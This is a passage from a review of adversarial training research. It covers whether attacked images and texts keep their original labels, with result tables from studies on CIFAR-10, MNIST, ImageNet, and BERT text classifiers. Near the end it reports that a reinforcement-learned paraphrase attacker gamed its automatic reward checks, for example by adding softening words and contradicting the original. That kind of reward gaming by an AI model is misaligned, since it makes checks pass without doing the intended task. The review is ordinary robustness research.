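Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, added entries to the label that identify how an image was altered, and gave them 3% of the weight. On ImageNet, the error under a 40-step PGD attack fell from 70.32% to 32.70%. The attack raised the error only 6 points above the clean error of 26.70%, compared with 38 points for standard adversarial training. An improvement this large needs confirmation from AutoAttack or an attack designed for the method, and they report neither.

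### Results with the same network and attacks

Li and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy in the table is for the best checkpoint. The method in the last row changes how the parameters are trained but leaves the labels hard.

| Method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
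| Hard label | 80.7% | 50.7% | 47.7% | 40.2% |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | 82.2% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 44.6% |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.4% | 55.8% | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Rectified labels (Dong and colleagues) | 82.9% | 54.6% | 49.1% | 48.8% |
| Two teachers and averaged parameters (Chen and colleagues) | 84.7% | 54.9% | 49.3% | 49.4% |
| Self-Guided Label Refinement | 82.9% | 56.4% | 51.2% | 50.2% |
| Hard label with weight perturbation | 82.1% | 55.4% | 50.6% | 49.9% |

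Every gain is smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD. Uniform label smoothing gains 3.0 points under PGD but only 0.7 under AutoAttack, and Self-Guided Label Refinement gains 5.7 and 3.5. The gain from weight perturbation also falls, from 4.7 points to 2.9, even though it doesn't change the labels, so a smaller gain under AutoAttack does not by itself show that soft labels mask gradients. Weight perturbation matches or beats every soft-label method except Self-Guided Label Refinement on the best AutoAttack result, so most of this improvement is possible without soft labels.

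Results from separate papers are harder to rank, even with the same network and attack. For a ResNet-18 trained with hard labels on CIFAR-10, Zhao, Chen and colleagues report 46.44% accuracy under AutoAttack, Li and colleagues 47.7% and Wu and colleagues 48.81%. That spread of 2.4 points is larger than the 1.57 points Wu and colleagues gained by changing only the labels.

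## The case for labelling what a person sees

Most rules for softening labels leave the original class with the highest probability, even if an attack has changed an image of a cat into one that people call a dog. The alternative is to label the altered image "dog", the class people see. If people see no class in the image, it gets no label and is left out of training. This follows the exact definition of robust error, under which every altered input has its own correct answer. The main argument for this approach is that a classifier is supposed to agree with people, and a label kept from the original image can teach it to disagree with them.

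### Small changes that alter the class

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) studies attacks that change an image's correct label but not the model's prediction. In one example, changing 20 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten 3 makes people see a 5, but a model that is too insensitive to such changes still classifies it as a 3.

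They call such an image an invariance adversarial example. Let f be the model and O the labelling oracle. An altered version x* of a correctly classified image x qualifies if

- f(x*) = f(x), so the model's answer stays the same;
- O(x*) ≠ O(x), and O(x*) is a real class, not "unrecognisable";
- ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, so the change is within the budget.

An ordinary adversarial example is the reverse, because the model's answer changes and the correct one does not.

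*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, did not require a limit on the size of the change. Without a limit, the attack is trivial, because anyone could replace an 8 with an ordinary 7 that the model happens to mistake for an 8.

Jacobsen and colleagues also show that a model can be almost perfect on test data and still have this weakness. Their classifier distinguishes points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, but ignores ten of the dimensions. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one along the ignored dimensions, and the classifier will still label it "inner". Ordinary attacks that keep a point on its own sphere fail on the inner sphere, so a test limited to them would miss the problem there.

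### Why no single budget works

Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that gives an image x a different true class. Suppose that for a photograph of a cat this size is 10/255, in a direction that makes it look like a dog, while a harmless change in contrast measures 30/255. With a training budget of up to 10/255, every inherited label is right, but the model may fail on the harmless change. With a budget of 30/255, training covers the harmless change but also teaches the model to call the dog-like image a cat.

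The distance between two images does not match how different they look to a person. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple. They then added random noise to the original photograph that changed it by the same Euclidean distance, but the noise was too faint to notice.

A better distance would solve this, but they prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every image x, all images of the same class are closer to x than any image of another class. With such a distance, we could classify every image correctly by keeping one reference image per class and assigning each new image to the class of the nearest reference. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance that is 0 for two images of the same class and 1 otherwise.

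The proof is about a distance that is right for every possible image, so it doesn't rule out an imperfect one that works well enough within a small perturbation budget.

### The study with handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, because it was the only image dataset on which models already resisted large perturbations. To turn an 8 into another digit, their automated attack rotates, shifts, shears and resizes training images of other digits to find the closest match to the 8. If the closest match is a 3, the attack groups the pixels that differ and tries copying different groups from the 3 into the 8. A generative model then picks the most convincing result. This version changed about 26 pixels on average. Another version blends the original with the aligned image and may change every pixel, but only by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale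 from 0 to 1.

The researchers made 100 images with each automated attack, and one researcher also edited 50 test images by hand. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the answers gave the same new digit.

| Change allowed | Class changed, automated attack | Class changed, edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 55% | not reported |
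| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Everyone gave the same answer for 98 of the 100 images of unaltered digits, and more than 90% of people agreed on the other two.

The next table compares three models. The first column of figures gives the usual robust accuracy, scored against the original labels. The other columns show how often each model agreed with people on images whose class the automated attacks had changed. The Binary-ABS model turns every pixel black or white before classifying the image.

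| Model | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.3 | Agreement, few pixels | Agreement, ε = 0.3 | Agreement, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 0% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| PGD training, ε = 0.3 | 92% | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Both robust models agreed with people less often than the ordinary model did. The column for ε = 0.3 covers only about 21 images, so one image changes the agreement rate by almost five percentage points, but all five robust models in the study showed the same pattern. When Tramèr and colleagues trained models with budgets from 0 to 0.4, agreement also fell as the budget grew.

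They then tested a published model that is mathematically proven to keep giving the original label for 87% of the test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically generated examples with that limit, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the 50 images edited by hand, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time.

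These low figures follow almost directly from the guarantee. People changed their answer for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the edited ones. A model that keeps its original answer, as guaranteed, is wrong on those images, so it would agree with people on about 63% of the automated images and 12% of the edited ones.

### How a model can learn to ignore the class

A model can ignore what defines a digit and still do well on the test set. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with features that are more robust than the class itself. In a simplified version of their example, each input has two numbers. The first is +½ or −½, and its sign is the correct class. The second is +1 or −1, and in the cleaned-up training data it nearly always has the same sign as the first.

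An attacker who can change each number by 0.99 can always flip the sign of the first number but never the sign of the second. Adversarial training with inherited labels therefore favours a classifier that uses only the second number. This classifier has almost perfect robust accuracy, yet the attacker can change the correct class of any input without changing the classifier's answer. In MNIST, the count of bright pixels is like the second number. It helps to identify an 8 in the dataset, even after changes of 0.4, but it does not determine whether a digit is an 8.

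If such features are the cause, varying them in the training data should help. When the researchers rotated and shifted the digits before each attack, the trained models agreed with people more often, but models trained with large budgets still did worse than an ordinary model.

Relabelling would not remove all of this effect. Even models trained with budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable than an ordinary model to the invariance examples, which use changes of 0.3 or 0.4. A change of less than 0.1 rarely turns one clear digit into another, so nearly all the inherited labels were probably correct, and labelling by perceived class would have changed few of them. The models had learned a correct rule for small changes but applied it to larger ones where it no longer held.

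### Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) sets out how a model should ideally respond to altered images. It should keep or change its answer as people do, and may give any answer when people see no class in the image. The paper's method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, uses the model's own predictions in place of human answers.

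The method is designed for budgets of about 16/255 on CIFAR-10, twice the usual size. Simply raising the budget works badly. Training with TRADES at 16/255 instead of 8/255 lowered clean accuracy from 80.53% to 75.30% and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 49.42% to 35.12%. With standard PGD training, the same change lowered clean accuracy from 81.12% to 64.93%.

Their method works as follows, with a maximum budget of 16/255:

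1. Train with a budget of 4/255 for the first quarter of the run, then raise it steadily to 16/255.
2. Up to 12/255, use the prediction for the clean image as the target for the altered one, as TRADES does. The researchers assume that people would not notice changes this small.
3. Above 12/255, alternate between two kinds of training step.
4. In one kind, run PGD with a budget of at least 16/255, which should make the image look like another class. Record the model's prediction for this image, then cut the perturbation back to the current budget. The target for the reduced version is α × (prediction for the clean image) + (1 − α) × (prediction for the strongly altered image).
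5. In the other kind, penalise the attack for visible changes, so that the image keeps its class, and use the prediction for the clean image as the target.

Suppose the model gives a clean picture of a frog 0.9 for "frog" and 0.1 for "deer", and the strongly altered version 0.2 and 0.8. With α = 0.8, the target is 0.76 for "frog" and 0.24 for "deer", so the label moves towards "deer" but "frog" keeps the higher probability.

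Step 4 uses the model's prediction as a rough substitute for a human answer, because a large perturbation made against an adversarially trained model is known to tend to look to people like the class the model now predicts. However, the attack selects the image because it misleads the model. If the model wrongly predicts "deer" and people still see a frog, the image still gets a partly "deer" label. Taking part of the label from the clean prediction limits the error, but training uses no human labels to correct it.

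Step 5 measures visible change with LPIPS, a distance based on a neural network's internal features. LPIPS could separate class-changing perturbations from harmless ones when computed with an adversarially trained network, but not with the standard network. The method therefore computes LPIPS using a running average of the weights of the model being trained.

The table compares the method with AWP, which is TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation. For the larger budget, Addepalli and colleagues chose Square Attack and RayS, two gradient-free attacks, because these tend to leave the perceived class unchanged.

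| Network | Method | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Square and RayS, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | AWP | 80.47% | 49.87% | 27.20% |
| ResNet-18 | Oracle-aligned | 80.24% | 50.88% | 29.56% |
| WRN-34-10 | AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% | 30.87% |
| WRN-34-10 | Oracle-aligned | 85.32% | 58.04% | 35.31% |

The new labels account for only part of the gain. On ResNet-18, setting α to 1, so that every target comes from the clean prediction, lowered clean accuracy from 80.24% to 79.29% and accuracy under a strong gradient attack at 8/255 from 51.40% to 50.60%. At 16/255, accuracy under the same attack rose from 22.73% to 23.65%. The method may lose some accuracy at 16/255 by design, because it is supposed to let the model change its answer when the image changes class. But a model that was easier to fool would also score lower, and a test against the original labels can't distinguish the two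 explanations.

### Training on images that people have relabelled

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), Rauter, Nocker and colleagues made 500 altered digits with the algorithm of Tramèr and colleagues. They asked ten people to classify each digit and used the most common answer as its label. For comparison, they also trained on 500 examples with inherited labels.

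In the table, ordinary robustness is accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.3. Invariance robustness is agreement with people on the hand-edited images from the earlier study.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Ordinary robustness | Invariance robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD, then 500 images with inherited labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
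| PGD, then 500 images with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| PGD and 500 images with human labels together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Human labels were better than inherited ones on all three measures. Training on the relabelled images after PGD training still undid much of the ordinary robustness, but mixing the two kinds of example from the start kept most of it. Compared with PGD training alone, the mixture had 9.9 points less ordinary robustness and 13.1 points more invariance robustness. The researchers calculated that the mixture is the best choice if between 43% and 90% of the attacks a model will face are invariance examples.

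The evidence for human labels is weaker than it looks in the table. When an ordinary model was trained further on the images with inherited labels, its clean accuracy fell to 7.9%, which is below chance. Wrong labels alone may not explain this collapse, because the automated attacks of Tramèr and colleagues had changed the class in at most 55% of cases, so many of the inherited labels should have been right. The training was also unstable. At one point in the mixed run, the model reached 87% ordinary robustness and 76% invariance robustness, well above its final figures. Both tests used only about 100 images. Rauter and colleagues also did not try the mixed training with inherited labels, so it is unknown how much the human labels contributed to the best result.

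### Discarding images or weakening the attack

Another option is to remove images during training if an attack has changed their class. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest this after finding that a ten-step training attack on CIFAR-10 had produced a picture that people saw as a dog, a horse or a mixture of both. They do not test the idea.

Recent methods do something similar without checking what the images show. Lee and colleagues find that removing hard examples improves robustness and helps adversarial training more than ordinary training. They remove images that are hard for the model, but those images may still be clear to people.

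Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, weakened the attack instead. They selected CIFAR-10 images that a model classified correctly but that a change of less than 0.8/255 could push into another class. Reducing the training attack on these images to 0.8/255, or leaving them unaltered, had almost no effect on the model's robustness, and the weak attack improved clean accuracy. Doing the same to the other images greatly reduced robustness. Full-strength attacks on images near the decision boundary therefore seem to add little robustness, whether or not their labels are wrong.

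*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) adds a duplicate of every class for altered images, so an altered image of a cat can go into a second "cat" class. When the model is in use, either answer counts as "cat". This drops the requirement that an altered image have the same label as the original, but it doesn't use the class a person sees as the label either.

### Objections about budgets and cost

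The MNIST results come from unusually large budgets. A change of 0.3 to 0.4 is about 77/255 to 102/255, which is at least roughly ten times the usual budget on CIFAR-10. At 0.5, an attacker could turn any MNIST image into a uniform grey square. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the same problem will affect other datasets once models resist larger changes. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 test images no longer show their original class at the usual budget, so the problem is smaller there but still exists.

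The amount of labelling required is a more serious objection. Rauter and colleagues collected ten answers per image. At that rate, labelling the ten million or so adversarial examples in a CIFAR-10 run would take about 100 million judgements. They needed only 5,000 for their 500 images, and could use the same labels for the whole run because the images do not depend on the model. But the PGD examples in that run kept their inherited labels, so this approach adds correctly labelled images without correcting the labels of the others.

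A smaller budget might make relabelling unnecessary. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) gives each image its own budget, which shrinks if PGD fools the model on that image and grows otherwise. On CIFAR-10, this raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 83.20% to 87.26%, while accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack fell only from 42.36% to 41.16%. The images with the smallest budgets often looked ambiguous, and a change of 16/255 could visibly turn them into another class.

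The loss of robustness was larger on ImageNet, where the comparison model had trained with a budget of 16/255. Clean accuracy rose from 50.99% to 62.71%, but accuracy under an attack of that size fell from 35.82% to 22.72%. These tests did not include AutoAttack, which had not yet been published. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) notes that MMA, another method with a separate budget for each image, did not beat standard adversarial training under AutoAttack.

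Going above the usual budget also gains little on CIFAR-10. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), one method's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.72% to 50.91% when the budget increased to 10/255 partway through training, while its clean accuracy fell from 82.09% to 77.57%.

The drawback of a smaller budget is that it also excludes large changes that leave the class intact. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, show a picture of a rose hip that stays recognisable under noise, blur and a change in colour saturation, each as large as 240/255. Another change of the same size turns it into a different class. They propose measuring how far a perturbation moves the image towards another class:

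threat(x, δ) = the largest value, over all unsafe directions u, of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u)

An unsafe direction u is one in which the image x eventually changes class. The distance at which it does so is g(x, u), and ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves the image in that direction. If the class changes after 5 units, a move of 4 units in that direction has a threat of 0.8, and a move of 4 units at right angles to it adds nothing. The true directions are unknown, so the method estimates them from training images of other classes. The proof by Tramèr and colleagues implies that the method can only approximate human judgement. Learned distances such as LPIPS have a further weakness because attackers can fool them too.

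### Text, where one word can be too much

In text, replacing "difference" with "sameness" can reverse the meaning of a question, while replacing several words with synonyms may leave it intact. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) tests both kinds of change on language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The antonym attack replaces one word and counts as successful if the model keeps its answer. This criterion assumes that the correct answer has changed, which is usually but not always true.

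The table gives their results for BERT, a widely used language model. SAFER trains on random synonym substitutions, and A2T is a more conventional form of adversarial training.

| Training | Accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

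SAFER gave the best protection against synonym substitutions but made the model more vulnerable to antonym substitutions. PGD training showed a similar tradeoff on MNIST. A2T did not make the model more vulnerable to antonyms, so training on synonyms does not always have this effect.

Balanced Adversarial Training adds a term to the loss that pulls the model's internal representation of a text towards its synonym version and pushes it away from its antonym version. The antonym version needs no label of its own, because the term requires only that the original label no longer applies. This is easier to establish than the new class and, for antonyms, needs no human labeller.

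## How often an attack changes the right answer

The more often an attack changes the class that people see, the weaker the case for copying the original label. An adversarial example is invalid if people see a different class in it, or none. Tramèr and colleagues deliberately produced many invalid MNIST digits, using much larger perturbation budgets than usual. The share of invalid examples seems to be under 10% for photographs attacked with the usual budget, and it is often several times higher for text.

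### CIFAR-10 images that fooled a robust model

Bartoldson and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a budget of 8/255. Their best model misclassified 2,629 of the attacked images. Three members of the research team then classified these 2,629 images at their own pace. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, also classified them. All four chose one of the ten classes for each image and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people later classified the unaltered versions.

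An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. The invalid images made up 28% of those that fooled the model and 7.3% of the whole test set.

In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the model. For example, one picture of a horse had become a fairly clear picture of a dog. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

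Removing the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, because its 7,371 correct answers are then out of 9,273 images instead of 10,000. The same change raises the estimate for people:

| Classifier | All attacked images | Valid images only |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 85.31% | not reported |

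The figures for people and GPT-4 are estimates because neither was tested on the 7,371 attacked images that the model classified correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people and GPT-4 would get all of these right. The attacks were designed to fool the model, so the table doesn't show how well people or GPT-4 would resist attacks designed to fool them.

### How far to trust the 7.3%

The often-repeated figure of about 10% invalid images comes from the estimated human error of 9.54%. This error is higher than the 7.3% share of invalid images because an image can be valid even if one or two people got it wrong.

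Some of that error is not due to the attack. The people classified about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly, 25% lower than their accuracy on the unaltered versions, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. That accuracy was therefore at most 89%, so at least 3 points of the 9.54% would have occurred without the attack. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and the ones that fool a good model are probably harder than average to classify.

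Other problems could make the 7.3% figure too low. If an image shows nothing recognisable and all four classifiers guess at random, at least two will pick the original label about 5% of the time, and the image will count as valid. Some of the 7,371 unexamined images may also have changed class while the model kept giving the old label. These would be invariance adversarial examples, which the study could not detect because it included only images that fooled the model.

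The study used only three people, all from the research team, so the rate could easily be a few points higher or lower in a larger study. But the rate would have to be far off for invalid images to be either negligible or the main reason that models fail. Nearly three quarters of the images that fooled the model were still recognisable by the study's rule.

A separate calculation in the same paper also points to a limit near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula to the loss under attack. With perfect synthetic data, it is

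L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and a loss of 0.48 remains. Their conversion from loss to accuracy, 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, turns this into 89.8%. Another formula they fitted leaves a loss of 0.52, which corresponds to 86.8%.

This agreement with the human estimate is suggestive, but the formula doesn't explain why the loss stops falling. Invalid images would have that effect, and so might a limitation of the one type of network they tested. They also extrapolate very far, estimating that matching people would take about 10^30 operations, while training their best model took a little over 10^21.

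These figures are all for attacks on finished models. For adversarial training, we would need to know how often the weaker attacks used during training produce invalid images. The paper's only evidence is one picture of a horse that came to look partly like a dog, which shows that this can happen but not how often.

### Why better models make it worse

Attacks on robust models change what people see much more often than attacks on ordinary models, which rarely do. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed this with larger photographs in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They altered photographs of animals using several versions of the same network, one with ordinary training and the others with adversarial training. Crowdworkers saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose one of nine classes, such as dog, frog or crab.

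The attacks could change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 30. Attacks on the ordinary network barely affected people's answers. When the attacks targeted a network adversarially trained against changes of up to 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class.

Attacks on the robust network could even make people see a chosen animal. People picked the target animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. Blending the photograph with a real picture of that animal, within the same perturbation budget, had no such effect.

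A likely reason is that adversarial training makes the network rely less on non-robust features. An attack then has to change features that people use too, such as the shape of an ear or the texture of fur.

The 90% does not apply to the usual CIFAR-10 benchmark. The photographs in this experiment have 150,528 colour values, and changing every one by 8/255 gives a distance of about 12. The budget of 30 is about two and a half times that. The short viewing time seems to matter less, since Gaziv and colleagues got similar results with times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds.

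Invalid images also matter more as models improve, because they make up a larger share of the remaining errors. If a future model reached 85% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 727 of the attacked images were still invalid, almost half of its 1,500 errors would be on images that people can't classify correctly either. Inherited labels may also become less reliable over a single training run. The network is not yet robust at the start, so the first attacks should mostly leave the class unchanged, but later attacks may change it more often. Neither study measured how the reliability of labels changes during training.

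A change far more visible than one of 8/255 can still leave the class unchanged. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which six people classified photographs covered with semi-transparent geometric patterns, with ten classes to choose from and no time limit. Their accuracy stayed above 93% even when the patterns were about half opaque, while much fainter patterns often sharply reduced the accuracy of most of the models tested.

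The study used only 25 images at each level of opacity, but the contrast with CIFAR-10 makes sense, because the patterns hide parts of an object without adding parts of another. The attack also doesn't use the model's gradients, so nothing steers the image towards a different class. For attacks like this, copying the original label is safe. Zimmerli and colleagues did so when they trained a ResNet-50 on a mixture of masked and clean photographs, and the network became much more robust to the patterns.

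### Text loses its label more often

*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) collects 1.5 million successful attacks on text classifiers, made with twelve automated methods. Five crowdworkers rated each text in a sample of 5,581 attacked texts for either positivity or toxicity, on a scale from 1 to 5. The original label counted as preserved if the median rating was on the correct side of 3, as it was for 67.6% of the texts.

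The rate depended heavily on the task. Comments that were originally toxic kept their label about 81% of the time, compared with 48% to 52% for the three sentiment datasets. Perhaps a toxic comment often contains several offensive words, so it stays toxic when one of them changes. The sentiment of a short review can depend on a single word. One attack replaced "the acting is amateurish" with "the acting is enthusiastic", which changed the classifier's prediction but also made the review positive.

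*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) also collected people's labels for unaltered texts. Its 378 participants labelled short reviews as positive or negative, with no neutral option. They gave the original label to 71.86% of the attacked texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones. So readers disagreed with the dataset on about 11% of the unaltered texts, and the attacks added about 17 points. The 67.6% from Asthana and colleagues covers only attacked texts, so it also includes this ordinary disagreement.

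Attacks written by people can change the sentiment of a text more often than automated attacks do, even when the people try to preserve it. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, people replaced words in film reviews. They could see how the classifier's prediction changed and were told to keep the meaning and grammar intact. Only 58% of their successful attacks kept the original sentiment, compared with 82% to 93% for four automated attacks.

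Human edits that failed to fool the classifier kept the review's sentiment 90% of the time, compared with 58% for those that succeeded. The automated attacks showed the same pattern, although some had very few failures to compare. We should expect this from a fairly accurate classifier, because making a negative review positive is one way to change its answer. A training set made only of successful attacks will therefore contain a larger share of wrong labels than the full set of attempted edits.

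### How the question changes the rate

Two of these studies tested the same attacks and got different results, and a third used a stricter question. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers saw a short fragment of text with a changed word highlighted and rated how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. An attack counted as valid only if raters at least somewhat agreed for every word it changed.

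| Attack | Sentiment kept, choice of positive or negative | Sentiment kept, average of ratings from 1 to 5 | Meaning kept for every changed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 93% | about 4% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 82% | about 1% |
| Genetic (faster version) | 84.2% | 86% | not tested |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 82% | not tested |

The very low figures in the last column partly reflect how the errors multiply. Hauser and colleagues collected ratings for single substitutions and estimated the share of valid attacks as

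Σ p(i) × v^i, summed over the number of changed words i

where p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, and v is the share of substitutions that raters accept. For TextFooler, raters accepted 24% of substitutions shown in context. At that rate, an attack that changes one word is valid 24% of the time, one that changes two words about 6%, and one that changes three words about 1%. The formula treats the substitutions as independent, which they are not.

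This question is too strict for labelling. If an attack changes "dull" to "horrible" in a negative review, the meaning changes but the review is still negative, so the inherited label is correct. The rates based on sentiment are more useful here.

The gap between the two sentiment columns is harder to explain. The texts in the first column had at most 50 words, while the second column covers full film reviews, in which the unchanged words can still convey the sentiment. Studies also treat neutral texts differently. When the only options are positive and negative, someone who sees no clear sentiment must guess, and will be right about half the time. The second column excludes texts with an average rating of exactly 3. Asthana and colleagues counted a median of 3 as a lost label for positive and negative texts, which may be one reason only 52.4% of their film reviews kept their label.

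Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words changed and the share of texts that kept their label. A tighter limit on the number of changed words, the closest equivalent to a smaller perturbation budget for images, may therefore do little to prevent wrong labels.

### Attacks that rewrite the whole sentence

A language model can also rewrite a sentence from beginning to end. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, started with a model trained to paraphrase and used reinforcement learning to turn it into an attacker. The model earned a reward when its paraphrase lowered the classifier's confidence in the correct label. It earned nothing if the paraphrase failed any of several automatic checks, including these:

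- A second model must give a probability below 20% that the paraphrase contradicts the original.
- The two sentences must have a similarity of at least 0.8, based on their internal representations in another model.
- A fourth model must consider the paraphrase acceptable English.

Three of the researchers then compared attacked sentences from financial news with the originals, without knowing which attack had produced each one. They judged whether an investor would see the same sentiment in both. By majority vote, 59% of the paraphrases kept the original label, compared with 50% for the strongest word-by-word attack under the same checks. Before reinforcement learning, the paraphrase model kept the label every time, but it fooled the classifier only about an eighth as often.

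Around four in ten paraphrases passed every automatic check but no longer matched their original label, though the test used only 41 original sentences and the exact rates are uncertain. The reward encouraged the model to find gaps in the checks. At one stage it learned to soften reviews by adding words such as "however" or "nonetheless", so the researchers banned these words. It also wrote paraphrases that contradicted the original, such as one saying that a film hits the mark when the original said it "fails to hit" it.

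Roth and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to measure how often the original label is still correct after an attack, so rates from different papers are hard to compare. Their own comparison of two attacks is more reliable because the same people judged both.

### Filtering out bad substitutions

The simplest way to reduce wrong labels in training is to reject attacked texts that differ too much from the original. Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted a substitution more often when the two words, or the two full texts, had a higher similarity score.

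A high similarity score for the full text does not ensure that a substitution keeps the meaning. BAE requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936 out of 1, yet people who saw its substitutions in context rated them only 1.85 out of 7 on average. BAE uses a language model to find words that fit the gap. "Good" and "bad" often fit equally well, and swapping them barely changes the similarity score of a long text.

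Comparing the individual words works better. When Hauser and colleagues required each replacement word to have a similarity of at least 0.5 to the original, BERT-Attack's success rate on a news dataset fell from 79% to 21%. The rate for two other attacks also fell, from 65% to 16% for PWWS and from 14% to 0.3% for BAE. Most of the successful attacks had therefore replaced words with ones that weren't close in meaning.

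Even this filter lets many bad substitutions through. TextFooler uses the same limit of 0.5, and people accepted only about a quarter of its substitutions. Morris and colleagues proposed much stricter limits of 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences. Hauser and colleagues object that these limits also reject many substitutions that people find acceptable. A filter can reduce the number of wrong labels, but it will also discard some correct and useful examples.

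### What the wrong labels do to training

If many inherited labels are wrong, training on them might reduce accuracy on ordinary text. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested their attack this way in *Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks*. They altered the training texts with the attack, which can insert, delete or replace words, kept the original labels, and trained the language model BERT on the altered and unaltered texts together.

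| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy with attacked texts added |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp (restaurant reviews) | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 90.4% | 91.2% |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| MNLI (the same task, more varied texts) | 85.1% | 84.7% |

Accuracy hardly changed, and Guo and colleagues concluded that most of the attacked texts had kept their label. In their human evaluation, three experts found that the label had survived in 85% of attacked IMDB reviews and 77% of attacked MNLI examples. Almost a quarter of the inherited labels on MNLI may therefore have been wrong, yet clean accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, so the accuracy test can miss many wrong labels.

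There are two likely reasons. The unaltered texts kept their correct labels and made up a large part of the training set. The wrong labels were attached to texts with unusual wording, so the model could learn them without changing how it treats normal text. To find this kind of damage, we need to test the model on texts whose correct label has changed.

The training method of Hauser and colleagues replaces important words with randomly chosen words of similar meaning and keeps the label. On Yelp, it cut TextFooler's success rate from 90% to 30% while clean accuracy stayed at about 97%. This result has the same limitation, because the test counts the original label as correct even when a substitution has changed the sentiment.

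Chen and colleagues tested for the opposite error with antonym attacks. Synonym training harmed BERT and did even more harm to RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pre-training. It cut the success rate of synonym attacks on RoBERTa from 31% to 10% but raised that of antonym attacks from 56% to 67%. Training with smaller batches made the trade-off worse.

In the simpler version of Balanced Adversarial Training, their remedy, the extra term in the loss is

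α × d(x, synonym version) + β × max(0, m − d(x, antonym version))

where d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, α and β are weights, and m is the distance that the antonym version should reach. Suppose both weights and m are 1, the synonym version is at distance 0.1 and the antonym version at 0.2. The term is then 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. If training moves the antonym version out to 0.7, the term falls to 0.4. The original text keeps its ordinary label and its ordinary loss.

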